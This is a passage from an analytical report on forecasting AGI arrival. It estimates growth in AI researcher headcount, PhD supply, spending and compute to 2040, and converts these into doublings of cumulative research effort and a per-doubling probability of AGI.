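In an extreme case Kabir mentions, Meta recruited a researcher with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and the researcher left after a year. If Meta had paid the full package, dividing it by $150,000 would have counted that one person as more than 6,000 researcher-years.

Some of the extra pay does reflect ability. A laboratory might reasonably expect more from one outstanding researcher than from three average ones, and Bloom and colleagues' method is meant to capture that difference. But a researcher whose pay doubles in a year doesn't become twice as able in that year. A better conversion would divide the pay bill by the going rate for AI researchers, which would remove increases that all of them receive. This requires a reliable record of AI researchers' pay over time, but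 the available figures are mostly company averages or press reports of exceptional offers.

### Whether computing is research effort

Computing does contribute to research. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and researchers who can run more experiments should make faster progress. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, says his team's computing costs far more than its employees, according to R&D World. A manager who spends that much on computing presumably thinks it's worth more than the extra people the same money could hire.

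Computing should count toward research effort, but much less than it does when a forecaster adds computing spending to pay and divides the total by a wage. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If a laboratory with Anthropic's proportions in the third quarter of 2026 quadruples its computing while its researchers and the price of computing stay the same, that method raises its effective number of researchers by a factor of 3.6. In the formula that Douglas and Verstyuk used, where computing has an exponent of 0.2, research output rises by a factor of only 4^0.2, or 1.3. That exponent may be too low for frontier laboratories, but even an exponent of 0.5 would only double output.

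Spending isn't even a reliable measure of computing. In each of those years, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres but quadrupled their computing power, because chips became more efficient. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter computing was on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Part of that quarter's jump in spending therefore went to higher prices rather than more computing.

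Davidson's overall estimate already includes a separate prior based on computing power. A forecaster who also includes computing in research effort, and then averages the research-effort and computing priors, counts the growth in computing twice.

### Projected spending to 2030

Most available figures for spending up to 2030 cover computing for all purposes. They come from companies' contracts and outsiders' estimates, neither of which shows how much will go to research.

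Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that about $447.5 billion of this falls before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, roughly three times the company's rate of computing spending in the third quarter of 2026. Reuters saw a draft in September that listed $518 billion in commitments, about 80% of which Anthropic either couldn't cancel or had to pay regardless of how much it used. Anthropic could still sign more contracts, so the total is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

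The investor Tunguz has spread OpenAI's $1.15 trillion of commitments over 2025 to 2035, in a model where computing spending reaches $173 billion in 2029 and $295 billion in 2030. Tunguz calls it "just a guess", and its starting point is far too low. It puts OpenAI's spending at $6 billion in 2025, but accounts published by Zitron show payments of $17.2 billion to Microsoft alone. Going from $17.2 billion in 2025 to $295 billion in 2030 would take growth of 76% a year, about half the rate at which OpenAI's research spending grew in 2025.

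Revenue and finance could stop the companies from getting even that far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It can't pay $116 billion a year for computing unless its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors make up the difference. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier laboratories. The companies that build most of the data centres have less room to increase spending. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing it.

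Power and chip supply limit how fast a company's computing can grow. OpenAI reported using about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If it tripled that every year until 2030, it would need about 460 gigawatts, nearly as much electricity as the whole United States uses on average. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew fourfold. Once a company uses a large part of all AI chips, its computing can grow only about as fast as the world's total.

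None of these limits applies directly to the number of researchers. An electricity shortage could halt spending growth in 2029 while universities kept training as many new AI researchers as before. A forecast that used projected spending in place of researcher-years would mostly predict data-centre construction.

### When spending can stand in for researcher-years

Spending is a fair substitute for researcher-years when researchers' pay rises in line with other skilled workers' pay and the share of the budget spent on computing or equipment stays steady. Research across a whole economy comes much closer to meeting these conditions than AI research does, because a boom in one field can't change the total very much. Davidson uses 4.3% a year as the typical growth of research effort, a figure that comes from economy-wide spending data.

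If the 4.3% includes money for laboratory equipment, someone could reasonably argue for counting AI's computing too, since counting only people in AI would compare two different things. But the mismatch is small as long as equipment's share of ordinary research budgets changes slowly, because the 4.3% would then be close to the growth in the number of researchers. Adding AI's computing would introduce a much larger error. Headcount is therefore the better measure for AI between 2020 and 2026, and spending is useful mainly as a warning that each researcher now has far more computing to work with.

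This could change if AI systems take over much of the research. Money spent on computing would then buy research labour directly, and a headcount would miss it. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its amended prospectus, warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Bloom and colleagues' conversion wouldn't solve the problem, because it divides spending by a skilled human's wage, which would no longer be the price of an extra year of research.

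## Projecting the research workforce to 2040

If the number of AI researchers keeps growing at 14% a year, the best guess for recent growth, there will be 6.3 times as many in 2040 as in 2026. Growth of 10% would give 3.8 times as many, and growth of 20% nearly 13 times. A fast-growing field may run short of people, jobs or money over fourteen years, so a projection needs both a growth rate and a check that the world could supply that many researchers.

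The projections here count only human researchers. They leave out AI systems that do research, however much those systems contribute.

### Published assumptions

Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% a year after that. The 11% comes from past growth in AI papers. The 4% is the average growth of US research and development over about eighty years, so using it implies that AI research will eventually grow no faster than research in general. Davidson called his forecasts beyond 2036 crude. His report focused on that year, and he had no particular evidence that growth would slow then. On his assumptions, the workforce would be 3.3 times as large in 2040 as in 2026.

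*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could soon fit a century of technological progress into a decade, uses a growth rate of 4% a year for human researchers in all fields. Like Davidson's, this figure comes from the 4.3% average that Bloom and colleagues calculated from US research spending since 1930. The paper treats 4% as a maximum because population growth, now about 1% a year and falling, must eventually limit growth in the number of researchers.

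The paper estimates that the world has roughly ten million working researchers, or about one person in 800, so their number can grow faster than the population for a long time before reaching that limit.

The main difficulty is that 4% describes research as a whole. One field can grow faster than the total for as long as its share of researchers keeps rising:

growth of AI researchers ≈ growth of all researchers + growth of AI's share

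If all research grows by 4% a year and AI research by 11%, AI's share of research rises by nearly 7% a year and doubles in about eleven years. If AI research grows by 25% a year, its share doubles in less than four years. Using 4% for AI from today would mean assuming that AI has already stopped gaining share, and there is little sign of that.

### Doctoral students

The best data on new researchers come from the United States, where computer science departments are awarding more doctorates than ever. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments in North America. In the 63 departments with complete records, computer science doctorates rose from 897 in 2020 to 1,351 in 2025, or 8.5% a year. More of the graduates specialised in AI and machine learning than in any other area.

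Most of these people started their doctorates several years ago, and fewer are starting now. The same departments took in 1,714 new computer science doctoral students in 2021 and 1,446 in 2025. The 2025 intake was 15% smaller than the 2024 intake. The Computing Research Association thinks the number of doctorates awarded may be at or near its peak.

The decline extends well beyond computing. *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master's and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, reports that the number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9% in 2025. The decline appears to have continued in 2026, when 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for the autumn than a year earlier, according to an Association of American Universities survey reported in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*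 (周, 2026), a Chinese news article.

The fall in new doctoral students in 2025 was probably caused by funding and visa problems, not a lack of interest. Between 2022 and 2025, doctoral applications to the departments in the Computing Research Association's sample rose by 88% from abroad and by 44% from within the country. Some applicants may have applied to more departments, but there was no shortage of applicants. 周 points out that a university unsure of its federal grants can hardly promise a student five or six years of support. The number of new doctoral students on temporary visas fell by 16.2% in 2025, compared with 4.4% for citizens and permanent residents.

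Enrolment in computing degrees is falling too. It dropped by 12.4% at four-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Master's students probably account for most of the graduate decline, since doctoral enrolment across all subjects fell by only 0.5%. The Computing Research Association found that the total number of computer science master's students had already fallen by roughly 26% in 2025. The decline in master's students matters for research because many AI researchers have no doctorate. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, of whom 42% have a doctorate and 34% have a master's degree as their highest qualification.

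By contrast, older data in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) show that the number of people completing a US master's degree specifically in AI nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023.

These declines will take years to reach the workforce. A student who would have started a doctorate in 2025 would have finished in about 2030, and someone who decided against a first degree in computing in 2026 would have finished a doctorate in about 2036. Doctoral students also do research while they train, and their total number is still rising because students from the large intakes of earlier years haven't left yet. The fall in enrolment is therefore stronger evidence for slow growth in the 2030s than for slow growth before 2030.

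### How many recruits each growth rate needs

People with new computing doctorates account for only a small part of the field's growth. US universities awarded 2,595 computing doctorates in 2024, including 295 in AI, according to NCSES. Increasing the number of US authors and inventors by 11% in a year, from 220,520, would require about 24,000 more people to join than leave. If 42% of these additional people had doctorates, as in the existing workforce, that would be about 10,000 people, nearly four times the number of computing doctorates awarded in 2024.

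The ten thousand needed for 11% growth is only about a fifth of the 45,929 science and engineering doctorates that US universities awarded in 2024, so that rate looks possible for now if people from other subjects keep moving into AI. Growth of 25% would take about 23,000 new doctorates in the first year, half of the 2024 total. By 2030 it would take 45,000 a year, or nearly everyone who earns a science or engineering doctorate in the United States.

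Growth of 11% a year would eventually run into the same problem. By 2040 the yearly increase would require about 40,000 people with doctorates, which is more than half of the science and engineering doctorates that would be awarded that year if the number grew by 3% a year until then. Immigration and recruits without doctorates could ease the shortage, but 11% growth would be harder to sustain in the late 2030s than today.

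### Recruits from other fields

Researchers in other fields, such as physics or statistics, can move into machine learning in about a year, while a student needs five or six to complete a doctorate. Many have probably done so, since about three quarters of the newcomers to computer science on arXiv had already published elsewhere. This inflow can stop suddenly, because each field has only so many people who are willing and able to move, and those who find it easiest tend to go first.

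High pay attracts these people, but it often first moves existing AI researchers between employers. NCSES counted 391 new US computing PhDs with jobs lined up in 2004, excluding postdoctoral posts, and 1,372 in 2024. The share of this group going to academic jobs fell from 53% to 28%. When a professor leaves for a company, the number of researchers stays the same, but the university loses a supervisor.

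For now, the number of professorships limits PhD training more than the number of people qualified to fill them does. The median department in the Computing Research Association's sample awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, and a third of new PhDs with known jobs stayed in academia. That is about 15 new academics a year for every 100 professors. Training could grow quickly if universities could afford to make them all professors, but most can't.

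Growth in computing could raise or lower demand for researchers. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the number of researchers grew by 14% a year over that period, capacity per researcher nearly tripled every year. Much of that capacity is used to answer customers' questions, but researchers have also gained a great deal. More computing per person should make an extra researcher worth more to a laboratory. But the same money could buy more chips, and the leading laboratories have so far spent most of their extra money on chips. If a shortage of electricity or finance stops computing from growing, companies might hire more people with the money they can't spend on chips, or they might cut spending on both.

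### Migration and China

The United States is attracting fewer researchers from abroad. Alonso (2026) reports in *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* that the number of international graduate students fell by 15% in autumn 2026. The number of foreign graduates working under the main post-study scheme fell for the first time in five years. The net inflow of AI authors and inventors fell by 92% from its 2022 peak to 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

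Migration affects the worldwide count of researchers much less than the US count. Someone who does AI research in Bangalore after failing to get a US visa still adds one researcher-year per year. Migration changes the world total only when it determines whether a person does AI research at all. This happens because some countries have few research jobs, but it affects far fewer people than you would expect from the headline figures.

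More top AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, 27% worked in China and 46% in the United States. The ratio of authors in China to authors in the United States therefore roughly doubled in three years. The 2022 figures come from a much smaller sample, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

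The shift has two causes. The share of these researchers who took their first degree in China has risen 11 percentage points since 2022, to 57%. Those who did are also more likely to stay, with 69% now working in China, up from 57%. The United States still gained more researchers from other countries than it lost.

US enrolment figures are therefore becoming a weaker guide to the world's AI workforce. If the United States had a third of all AI researchers and its number stopped growing, the number elsewhere would at first have to grow by nearly 17% a year to keep the world total growing at 11%. That is demanding, but within the range of recent estimates for the field as a whole.

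### Official projections and the effect of AI tools

The US government expects much slower growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) shows the number of computer and information research scientists rising by 21.8% between 2025 and 2035, or 2% a year, and the number of data scientists rising by 34.6%, or 3% a year. Both increases are far above the 3.5% projected for all jobs over the same decade.

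The first of these occupations includes only a small part of the AI field, although it sounds like the right one for a forecast. FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* gives the increase as 8,400 jobs, which implies that about 39,000 people work in the occupation now. The US has nearly six times as many AI authors and inventors, so most people who do AI research must have other job titles, such as software developer or professor. The projection doesn't cover how many more people with those titles will take up AI research.

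The Bureau of Labor Statistics also assumes that technology will keep advancing at its historical pace. It warns that if progress becomes much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". Its figures are best read as projections of what would happen if AI had ordinary effects on the job market.

It expects those effects to raise demand for computing workers, but they could either raise or lower demand for researchers. If AI tools halve the human work needed for each experiment, a laboratory that responds by running three times as many experiments needs 50% more researchers, while one that runs only 50% more experiments needs 25% fewer.

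The leading laboratories have so far kept hiring even as they use AI in their own work. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, while its employees had access to the company's own AI models. This is weak evidence about researchers, since many of the new staff work in sales or support, but it would be odd for a company that needed fewer researchers to grow so fast.

Demand for human researchers could fall later if AI systems become able to do most of a researcher's job. If AGI follows soon after, this hardly matters, because the forecast ends when AGI arrives. A long period in which AI does most of the research and people do the rest would be a bigger problem for the projection. The number of human researchers might then stop growing while total research effort rose faster than ever, and a forecast based on human headcount would give too low a probability of AGI. *Preparing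 for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends, compared with 4% a year for human researchers.

### A feasibility check

A simple way to test a growth rate is to see how many people it implies by 2040. CSET estimated that 519,000 people in the United States work on developing AI. After fourteen years of 11% annual growth, there would be 2.2 million. At 25%, there would be 11.8 million, which is more than the number of researchers in all subjects worldwide today and about one in fifteen US jobs.

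This comparison makes the result look too large because most of CSET's 519,000 are engineers rather than researchers, but also too small because they all work in one country. *Talent in talent out*, by the European think tank interface, tracked 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide. If that number grew by 25% a year, it would reach 36 million by 2040.

Stanford HAI's narrower count of about 523,000 people, which excludes China, is a fairer test. If China has 41% of the world's AI researchers, the same as its share of NeurIPS authors, the total is about 890,000, or 9% of the world's ten million researchers. This figure is rough because it includes some people who write software and whom official statistics would not class as researchers, and because China's share of the whole field may differ from its share of one conference.

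If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, it will rise from 890,000 to 3.8 million by 2040. If the number of researchers in all subjects grows by 4% a year, it will reach 17.3 million, and 22% of them will work on AI. If the total grows only as fast as the population, at 1% a year, a third of all researchers would have to work on AI. That would be a very large share for one field, but AI is becoming part of the work in many others, and a chemist who develops new AI methods for chemistry could count as an AI researcher.

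At 25% annual growth, the starting figure of 890,000 would reach 20 million by 2040, more than the projected number of researchers in all subjects together. The projection would be implausible even if the starting figure were halved. More than half of the world's researchers would still work on AI, and the field would reach any given share of the workforce less than four years later. Growth could stay at 25% only if tens of millions of people who would not otherwise have become researchers did so, or if "researcher" came to mean something much broader.

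### How growth levels off

Science as a whole once grew about as fast as AI research does now. During the 1960s, the number of doctorates US universities awarded each year tripled to nearly 30,000, growing by almost 12% a year. In 1980 they awarded about 31,000, compared with the roughly 90,000 they would have awarded if that growth had continued.

The number has since risen slowly, to 58,131 in 2024. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* (2026) gives an average growth rate of 3.0% a year since 1958, but much of the increase came in the first fifteen years. Science and engineering doctorates grew by only 1.4% a year between 2019 and 2024.

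Growth fell from about 12% to almost nothing within a few years. The boom had depended on growth in federal research money and university posts. When that stopped, students had less reason to start a doctorate. AI research depends on company budgets in a similar way, so its growth could also slow quickly. A forecaster shouldn't assume a small, regular decline each year.

A popular field can still outgrow science as a whole for a long time. The number of new US computing PhDs with jobs lined up grew by an average of 6.5% a year between 2004 and 2024, and Davidson gives 8.6% a year as the high end for the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. Growth of 11% a year until 2040 would be faster than both, and AI would have to grow that fast from an already large base. This is another reason to think that 11% is more likely to be too high than too low after about 2035.

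### Four growth paths

The forecast uses four paths for the number of human AI researchers, all starting at the end of 2026. The table gives the size of the workforce relative to 2026. The last column assumes that 9% of the world's researchers now work on AI and that the world total grows by 4% a year.

| Path | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | AI's share of all researchers in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount frozen | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
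| 11% a year | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 22% |
| 25% a year | 2.4 | 7.5 | 22.7 | 116% (impossible) |
| 25% a year to 2030, then 4% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 18% |

Growth of 11% a year fits the evidence best. It is slightly below the best guess for recent growth, and the actual rate will probably start higher and end lower. For example, growth that falls steadily from 14% to 8% by 2040 leads to about the same number of researchers. Davidson also assumed 11% until 2036, followed by a drop to 4%. That drop would make the 2040 workforce 3.3 times its 2026 size instead of 4.3 times, which affects only the last of the three forecast dates.

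Headcount is unlikely to stay constant while the number of doctoral students is rising and China's research workforce is growing quickly. It would take something like a collapse in funding, or AI tools good enough that employers hire only to replace people who leave. A constant headcount is useful mainly as a baseline, because it shows how much of the forecast comes from workforce growth. Research would continue at its 2026 level, so cumulative effort would keep rising.

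Growth of 25% a year until 2030 is possible but would be surprising. The field would need about 1.3 million more people in four years, equal to an eighth of the world's current researchers. It would also have to grow faster than 20% a year, the top of the range for 2020 to 2026, while US universities are taking in fewer doctoral students. The main argument for such fast growth is that leading conferences and frontier laboratories have grown at least this fast. The sharp drop to 4% after 2030 resembles the slowdown in US doctorates after 1970. Because so much of this path's growth comes early, its workforce stays larger than that of the 11% path until 2038.

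Growth of 25% all the way to 2040 fails the feasibility check for human researchers, so it serves only as an upper bound.

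## Counting the doublings of cumulative effort by 2030, 2035 and 2040

The growth paths give the number of researchers in each future year. To count doublings of cumulative effort, a forecaster also needs to know how the present workforce compares with all past AI research. If two fields have the same number of researchers and the same growth rate, the one with less past research will double its cumulative effort sooner.

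The flow-to-stock ratio, r, is this year's researcher-years divided by cumulative effort so far. If r is 0.15, a year of work by the 2026 workforce adds 15% to the total. At that rate, the same workforce would take about 6.7 years (1/0.15) to match all the AI research effort to date.

### From headcount to doublings

Let R be cumulative effort at the end of 2026 and L the number of researchers at that date, so that r = L/R. Suppose headcount grows at a continuous rate g, meaning a rate that compounds at every moment instead of once a year. After t years there are L · e^(gt) researchers. The researcher-years they add over T years are the area under the headcount curve:

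L · (e^(gT) − 1)/g

Adding this to R and then dividing by R gives M, the factor by which cumulative effort grows:

M = 1 + r · (e^(gT) − 1)/g

If headcount stays constant, the field adds L researcher-years every year and the formula becomes M = 1 + rT. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of M, so M = 2 is one doubling, M = 3 is about 1.6, and M = 4 is two.

The same sum works for anything that grows by a fixed percentage. Bartlett (1978) used it in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* to calculate how much of a resource the world will consume if consumption keeps growing.

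A path that changes speed needs one calculation for each stretch, and the second stretch starts from the headcount at the end of the first. With growth g₁ for T₁ years and then g₂ for T₂ years,

M = 1 + r · (e^(g₁T₁) − 1)/g₁ + r · e^(g₁T₁) · (e^(g₂T₂) − 1)/g₂

Here is the full calculation for growth of 11% a year to the end of 2035, with r = 0.15.

1. Convert 11% a year to a continuous rate: g = ln 1.11 = 0.1044.
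2. Find the growth in headcount over nine years: e^(gT) = 1.11^9 = 2.558.
3. Find the work added, in years of work by the 2026 workforce: (2.558 − 1)/0.1044 = 14.9.
4. Multiply by r to express it as a share of past effort: 14.9 × 0.15 = 2.24.
5. Add the past effort itself: M = 3.24.
6. Take the base-2 logarithm: 1.70 doublings.

The rough estimate of 890,000 AI researchers would mean 5.9 million researcher-years up to 2026 and another 13.3 million by the end of 2035. If the true headcount were half as large, both figures would halve and the number of doublings would be the same. The forecast depends only on the ratio, but its numerator and denominator must use the same definition of a researcher. Dividing a broad count of AI developers by a cumulative total based on published authors would make r far too high.

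### How large the ratio is

Nobody has counted the researcher-years since 1956, so a forecaster has to infer r from how fast the field has grown. This is easy for a field that has always grown at the same rate. If each year's work is 1.11 times the previous year's, then all the earlier years together come to

L · (1/1.11 + 1/1.11² + 1/1.11³ + …) = L/0.11

or about nine times the current year's work. The ratio is therefore 0.11, the same as the growth rate.

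Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used this shortcut in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, which studied how the costs of 51 products and technologies fell as cumulative production rose. Their records usually didn't go back to the start of production, so they estimated the missing total by dividing the first recorded year's output by the growth rate. Slower growth implies a larger missing total. For milk, whose production grew by only about 0.8% a year, the missing total is roughly 125 times the first recorded year's output.

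Their version leaves the current year out of the past total. Including it lowers the ratio from 0.11 to 0.099, and the continuous formula gives 0.104. So r is about 0.10 for a field with a long history of 11% growth.

A recent surge in hiring raises the ratio, because headcount can triple in a few years while cumulative effort takes much longer to do so. After T years of growth at a new rate, the ratio is r · e^(gT)/M, where r is the old ratio, e^(gT) is the factor by which headcount has grown, and M is the factor by which cumulative effort has grown. For example, suppose AI research had long grown by 11% a year and then grew by 20% a year from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026. Headcount would have risen 2.99-fold and cumulative effort 2.14-fold, so the ratio would have risen from 0.104 to 0.146.

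The table gives the ratio at the end of 2026 for several possible histories.

| Growth in the number of researchers | Flow-to-stock ratio |
|---|---|
| 11% a year throughout | 0.10 |
| 11%, then 14% from the end of 2020 | 0.12 |
| 14% a year throughout | 0.13 |
| 11%, then 20% from the end of 2020 | 0.15 |
| 11%, then 17% from the end of 2012 | 0.15 |
| 11%, then 40% from the end of 2020 | 0.26 |

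The main forecast uses a ratio of 0.15. This fits growth of 20% a year since 2020, the top of the reasonable range for the whole field, or 17% a year since 2012, close to the estimate for formally published AI authors. The best guess of 14% a year since 2020 would give a ratio of 0.12 or 0.13, so 0.15 is a little high. A ratio of 0.25 would need growth of nearly 40% a year since 2020. Frontier laboratories may have grown that fast, but the evidence on papers and authors doesn't support that rate for the whole field.

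Davidson's calculations assume that headcount and cumulative effort were already growing at the same rate in 1956. With constant growth of 11% a year since then, this gives a ratio of about 0.10. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy report, he examined the effect of a change in growth by comparing two hypothetical fields. One grows by 16% a year from 1956 to 2036, and the other by 11% until 2020 and 16% after that. By the formula above, cumulative effort doubles 3.4 times between 2020 and 2036 in the first field but only 3.0 times in the second, because the second had done more work by 2020 relative to its size that year.

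The next table shows how much the ratio matters if the number of researchers grows by 11% a year from now on.

| Flow-to-stock ratio | Doublings by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

With a ratio of 0.12, the count for 2040 is 2.3 doublings. Errors in the ratio are tolerable because the logarithm limits their effect. A forecaster who uses 0.15 when the true ratio is 0.10 overcounts by at most log₂ 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, however far ahead the forecast goes. The overcount is 0.2 doublings by 2030 and nearly 0.5 by 2040.

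A ratio of 0.25 combined with 11% growth also implies that the field's growth falls sharply at the end of 2026, from something like 40% a year to 11%. That could happen, but a forecaster who chooses a high ratio because of a recent surge should have some reason to think the surge is over.

### The doublings on each path

The table uses r = 0.15 and counts doublings from the end of 2026 to the end of each year.

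| Path | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount frozen | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 11% a year | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 25% a year (upper bound) | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 25% a year to 2030, then 4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The workforce's growth rate has little effect on the number of doublings by 2030. Even 25% growth a year, which would give the field 2.4 times as many researchers as now, adds only 0.3 doublings compared with no growth. This is because a workforce that stayed at its current size would still do most of the work, including four fifths of what the 11% growth path adds by 2030. The flow-to-stock ratio matters more, since raising it from 0.10 to 0.25 gives twice as many doublings on the 11% path.

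By 2040 the paths range from 1.6 to 4.0 doublings, or from 1.6 to 2.7 without the 25% upper bound. By then, new researchers have had time to build up years of work. A frozen workforce would have done less than half of the work added on the 11% path.

If the workforce stopped growing, cumulative effort would keep doubling, but each doubling would take longer. The first would finish in 2033, the second at the end of 2046 and the third in 2073. According to Davidson, with a constant workforce, cumulative effort in the long run rises by 1% only when the number of years of research has risen by 1%.

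Doublings slow down on the 11% path too, though much less. Cumulative effort initially grows faster than headcount, because r is 0.15 and g is only 0.104. At that initial rate, a doubling would take 4.6 years. As the effect of the past surge wears off, r falls towards 0.104 and the doubling time rises towards 6.6 years. On the 25% path, doublings speed up because headcount grows faster than cumulative effort, raising r from 0.15 to 0.22 by 2040.

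Early growth adds more to cumulative effort by 2040 than late growth does. The path that slows from 25% to 4% has fewer researchers in 2040 than the 11% path, yet it has accumulated slightly more doublings. Someone who joins in 2028 contributes twelve years of work by 2040, compared with two for someone who joins in 2038. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes a more extreme slowdown, with human research labour doubling every year until 2029 and then growing by 10% a year. Because late growth adds less, dropping from 11% growth to 4% after 2036, as Davidson assumed, lowers the count for 2040 only from 2.53 doublings to 2.46.

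Uneven growth from year to year also matters little. Lafond and colleagues show that cumulative output grows at the same average rate as yearly output but much more smoothly. In their 39 years of data on primary aluminium, both grew by about 9% a year, but the standard deviation of growth was about 26 percentage points for yearly output and 4 for cumulative output. Similarly, one poor year for hiring would have little effect on the number of doublings in cumulative AI research effort, while a lasting change in the growth rate would show up gradually.

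### Two common mistakes

Doublings of the workforce are easily mistaken for doublings of cumulative effort, but the two counts differ. At 11% annual growth, headcount doubles 2.1 times by 2040, while cumulative effort doubles 2.5 times. The error is largest if the workforce stops growing. Headcount then never doubles, which would imply no chance of AGI, although cumulative effort still doubles 1.6 times. At 25% growth, counting headcount overstates the doublings, giving 4.5 instead of the 4.0 for cumulative effort.

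Davidson also considered a method based on each year's headcount alone. It makes the number of trials in a year proportional to the logarithm of the number of people working that year. Extra researchers then bring diminishing returns within a year, but research doesn't get harder as past work accumulates. This method doesn't count headcount doublings either, because a workforce that stopped growing would still get the same number of trials every year. Davidson found the results plausible but preferred cumulative effort, because he saw no simple way to derive the alternative from Jones's model of research.

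The other mistake is to enter a yearly percentage as the continuous rate g. Since e^0.25 is 1.284, setting g to 0.25 makes headcount grow by 28.4% a year instead of 25%. The correct value is ln 1.25, or 0.223. For 11% growth the mistake adds only 0.06 doublings by 2040, but for 25% growth it raises the count from 4.0 to 4.3. A forecaster can catch it by checking that e^(gT) equals the headcount multiple. Fourteen years of 25% growth multiplies headcount by 22.7, while the wrong rate gives 33.1.

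A spreadsheet that adds up whole years will give slightly different answers from the formula, even when it is correct. On the 11% path, a spreadsheet that counts 15% as the work done during 2026 and makes 2027's total 11% larger gives 2.59 doublings by 2040, compared with 2.53 from the formula. The formula uses 15% as the rate at the end of 2026, so its headcount starts growing about half a year later.

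## Setting the chance of AGI per doubling

To turn a count of doublings into a forecast, we need the chance that a doubling produces AGI. In the main case, that chance was about 5% for the first doubling after 1956 and is 3.4% for the one that begins at the end of 2026. The estimate has fallen because research effort has doubled about ten and a half times since 1956 without producing AGI. The starting figure depends on how hard ambitious research goals usually are and how fast research fields usually grow. Both are judgements, and the second is especially doubtful.

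### Why every doubling gets the same chance

In Jones's model of research, the level of AI technology, A, rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where L is the number of researchers and φ reflects how past progress affects new work. To relate A to cumulative effort, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. Adding up L gives cumulative effort, R. If φ is below 1, the result is

A^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δ · R

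and solving for A gives

A = k · R^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

and k, like δ, is a constant. If φ is 0.5, then m is 2, and 1% more cumulative effort raises A by 2.01%. If φ is −1, so that past progress makes new progress harder, m is 0.5 and the same effort raises A by 0.5%. In both cases the percentage is the same for a field with a thousand researcher-years behind it as for one with a million.

The other premise is that each 1% rise in A is equally likely to be the one that brings AGI. It follows that each 1% rise in R is as likely to bring AGI as any other 1% rise in R, and each doubling of R is as likely to as any other doubling. The forecaster doesn't need to know φ, because m only changes how many 1% rises in A fit into a doubling of R.

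There is good evidence that φ is below 1. If it were 1, the growth rate of A would be δ · L, and a field with twice as many researchers would progress twice as fast. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If φ were 1, that many researchers would have made chips improve more than 18 times as fast. They also found that research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms.

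The premise about A is harder to defend, partly because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Equal percentage steps in A are also equal percentage steps in the square of A, but they are equal absolute steps in the logarithm of A, so the premise would mean something different if we measured the technology by the logarithm. Davidson gives two reasons for using percentage steps. They suit someone who doesn't know within several orders of magnitude how much progress AGI needs, and impressive breakthroughs don't seem to him to become more frequent with each successive 1% increase in A. He acknowledges that the second reason is only an impression.

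Counting cumulative effort also treats ten years of work by 1,000 people as equal to one year by 10,000, although some research has to wait for earlier results. It ignores that rapid hiring is a sign of progress, since people join a field when it is going well.

Doubling the number of researchers may not double their output either, because some of them will duplicate each other's work. Davidson leaves this out because it would slow AI and other fields alike, and his method only compares them. That is right while growth is steady, but if hiring stopped, duplication would stop getting worse, so progress would slow somewhat less than the count of doublings implies.

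### The problem with counting researcher-years equally

A simpler rule would give every researcher-year the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI, Jones's model leads to this rule only when φ is exactly 1, because each researcher-year then raises A by the same percentage. Davidson sees no evidence that φ is exactly 1.

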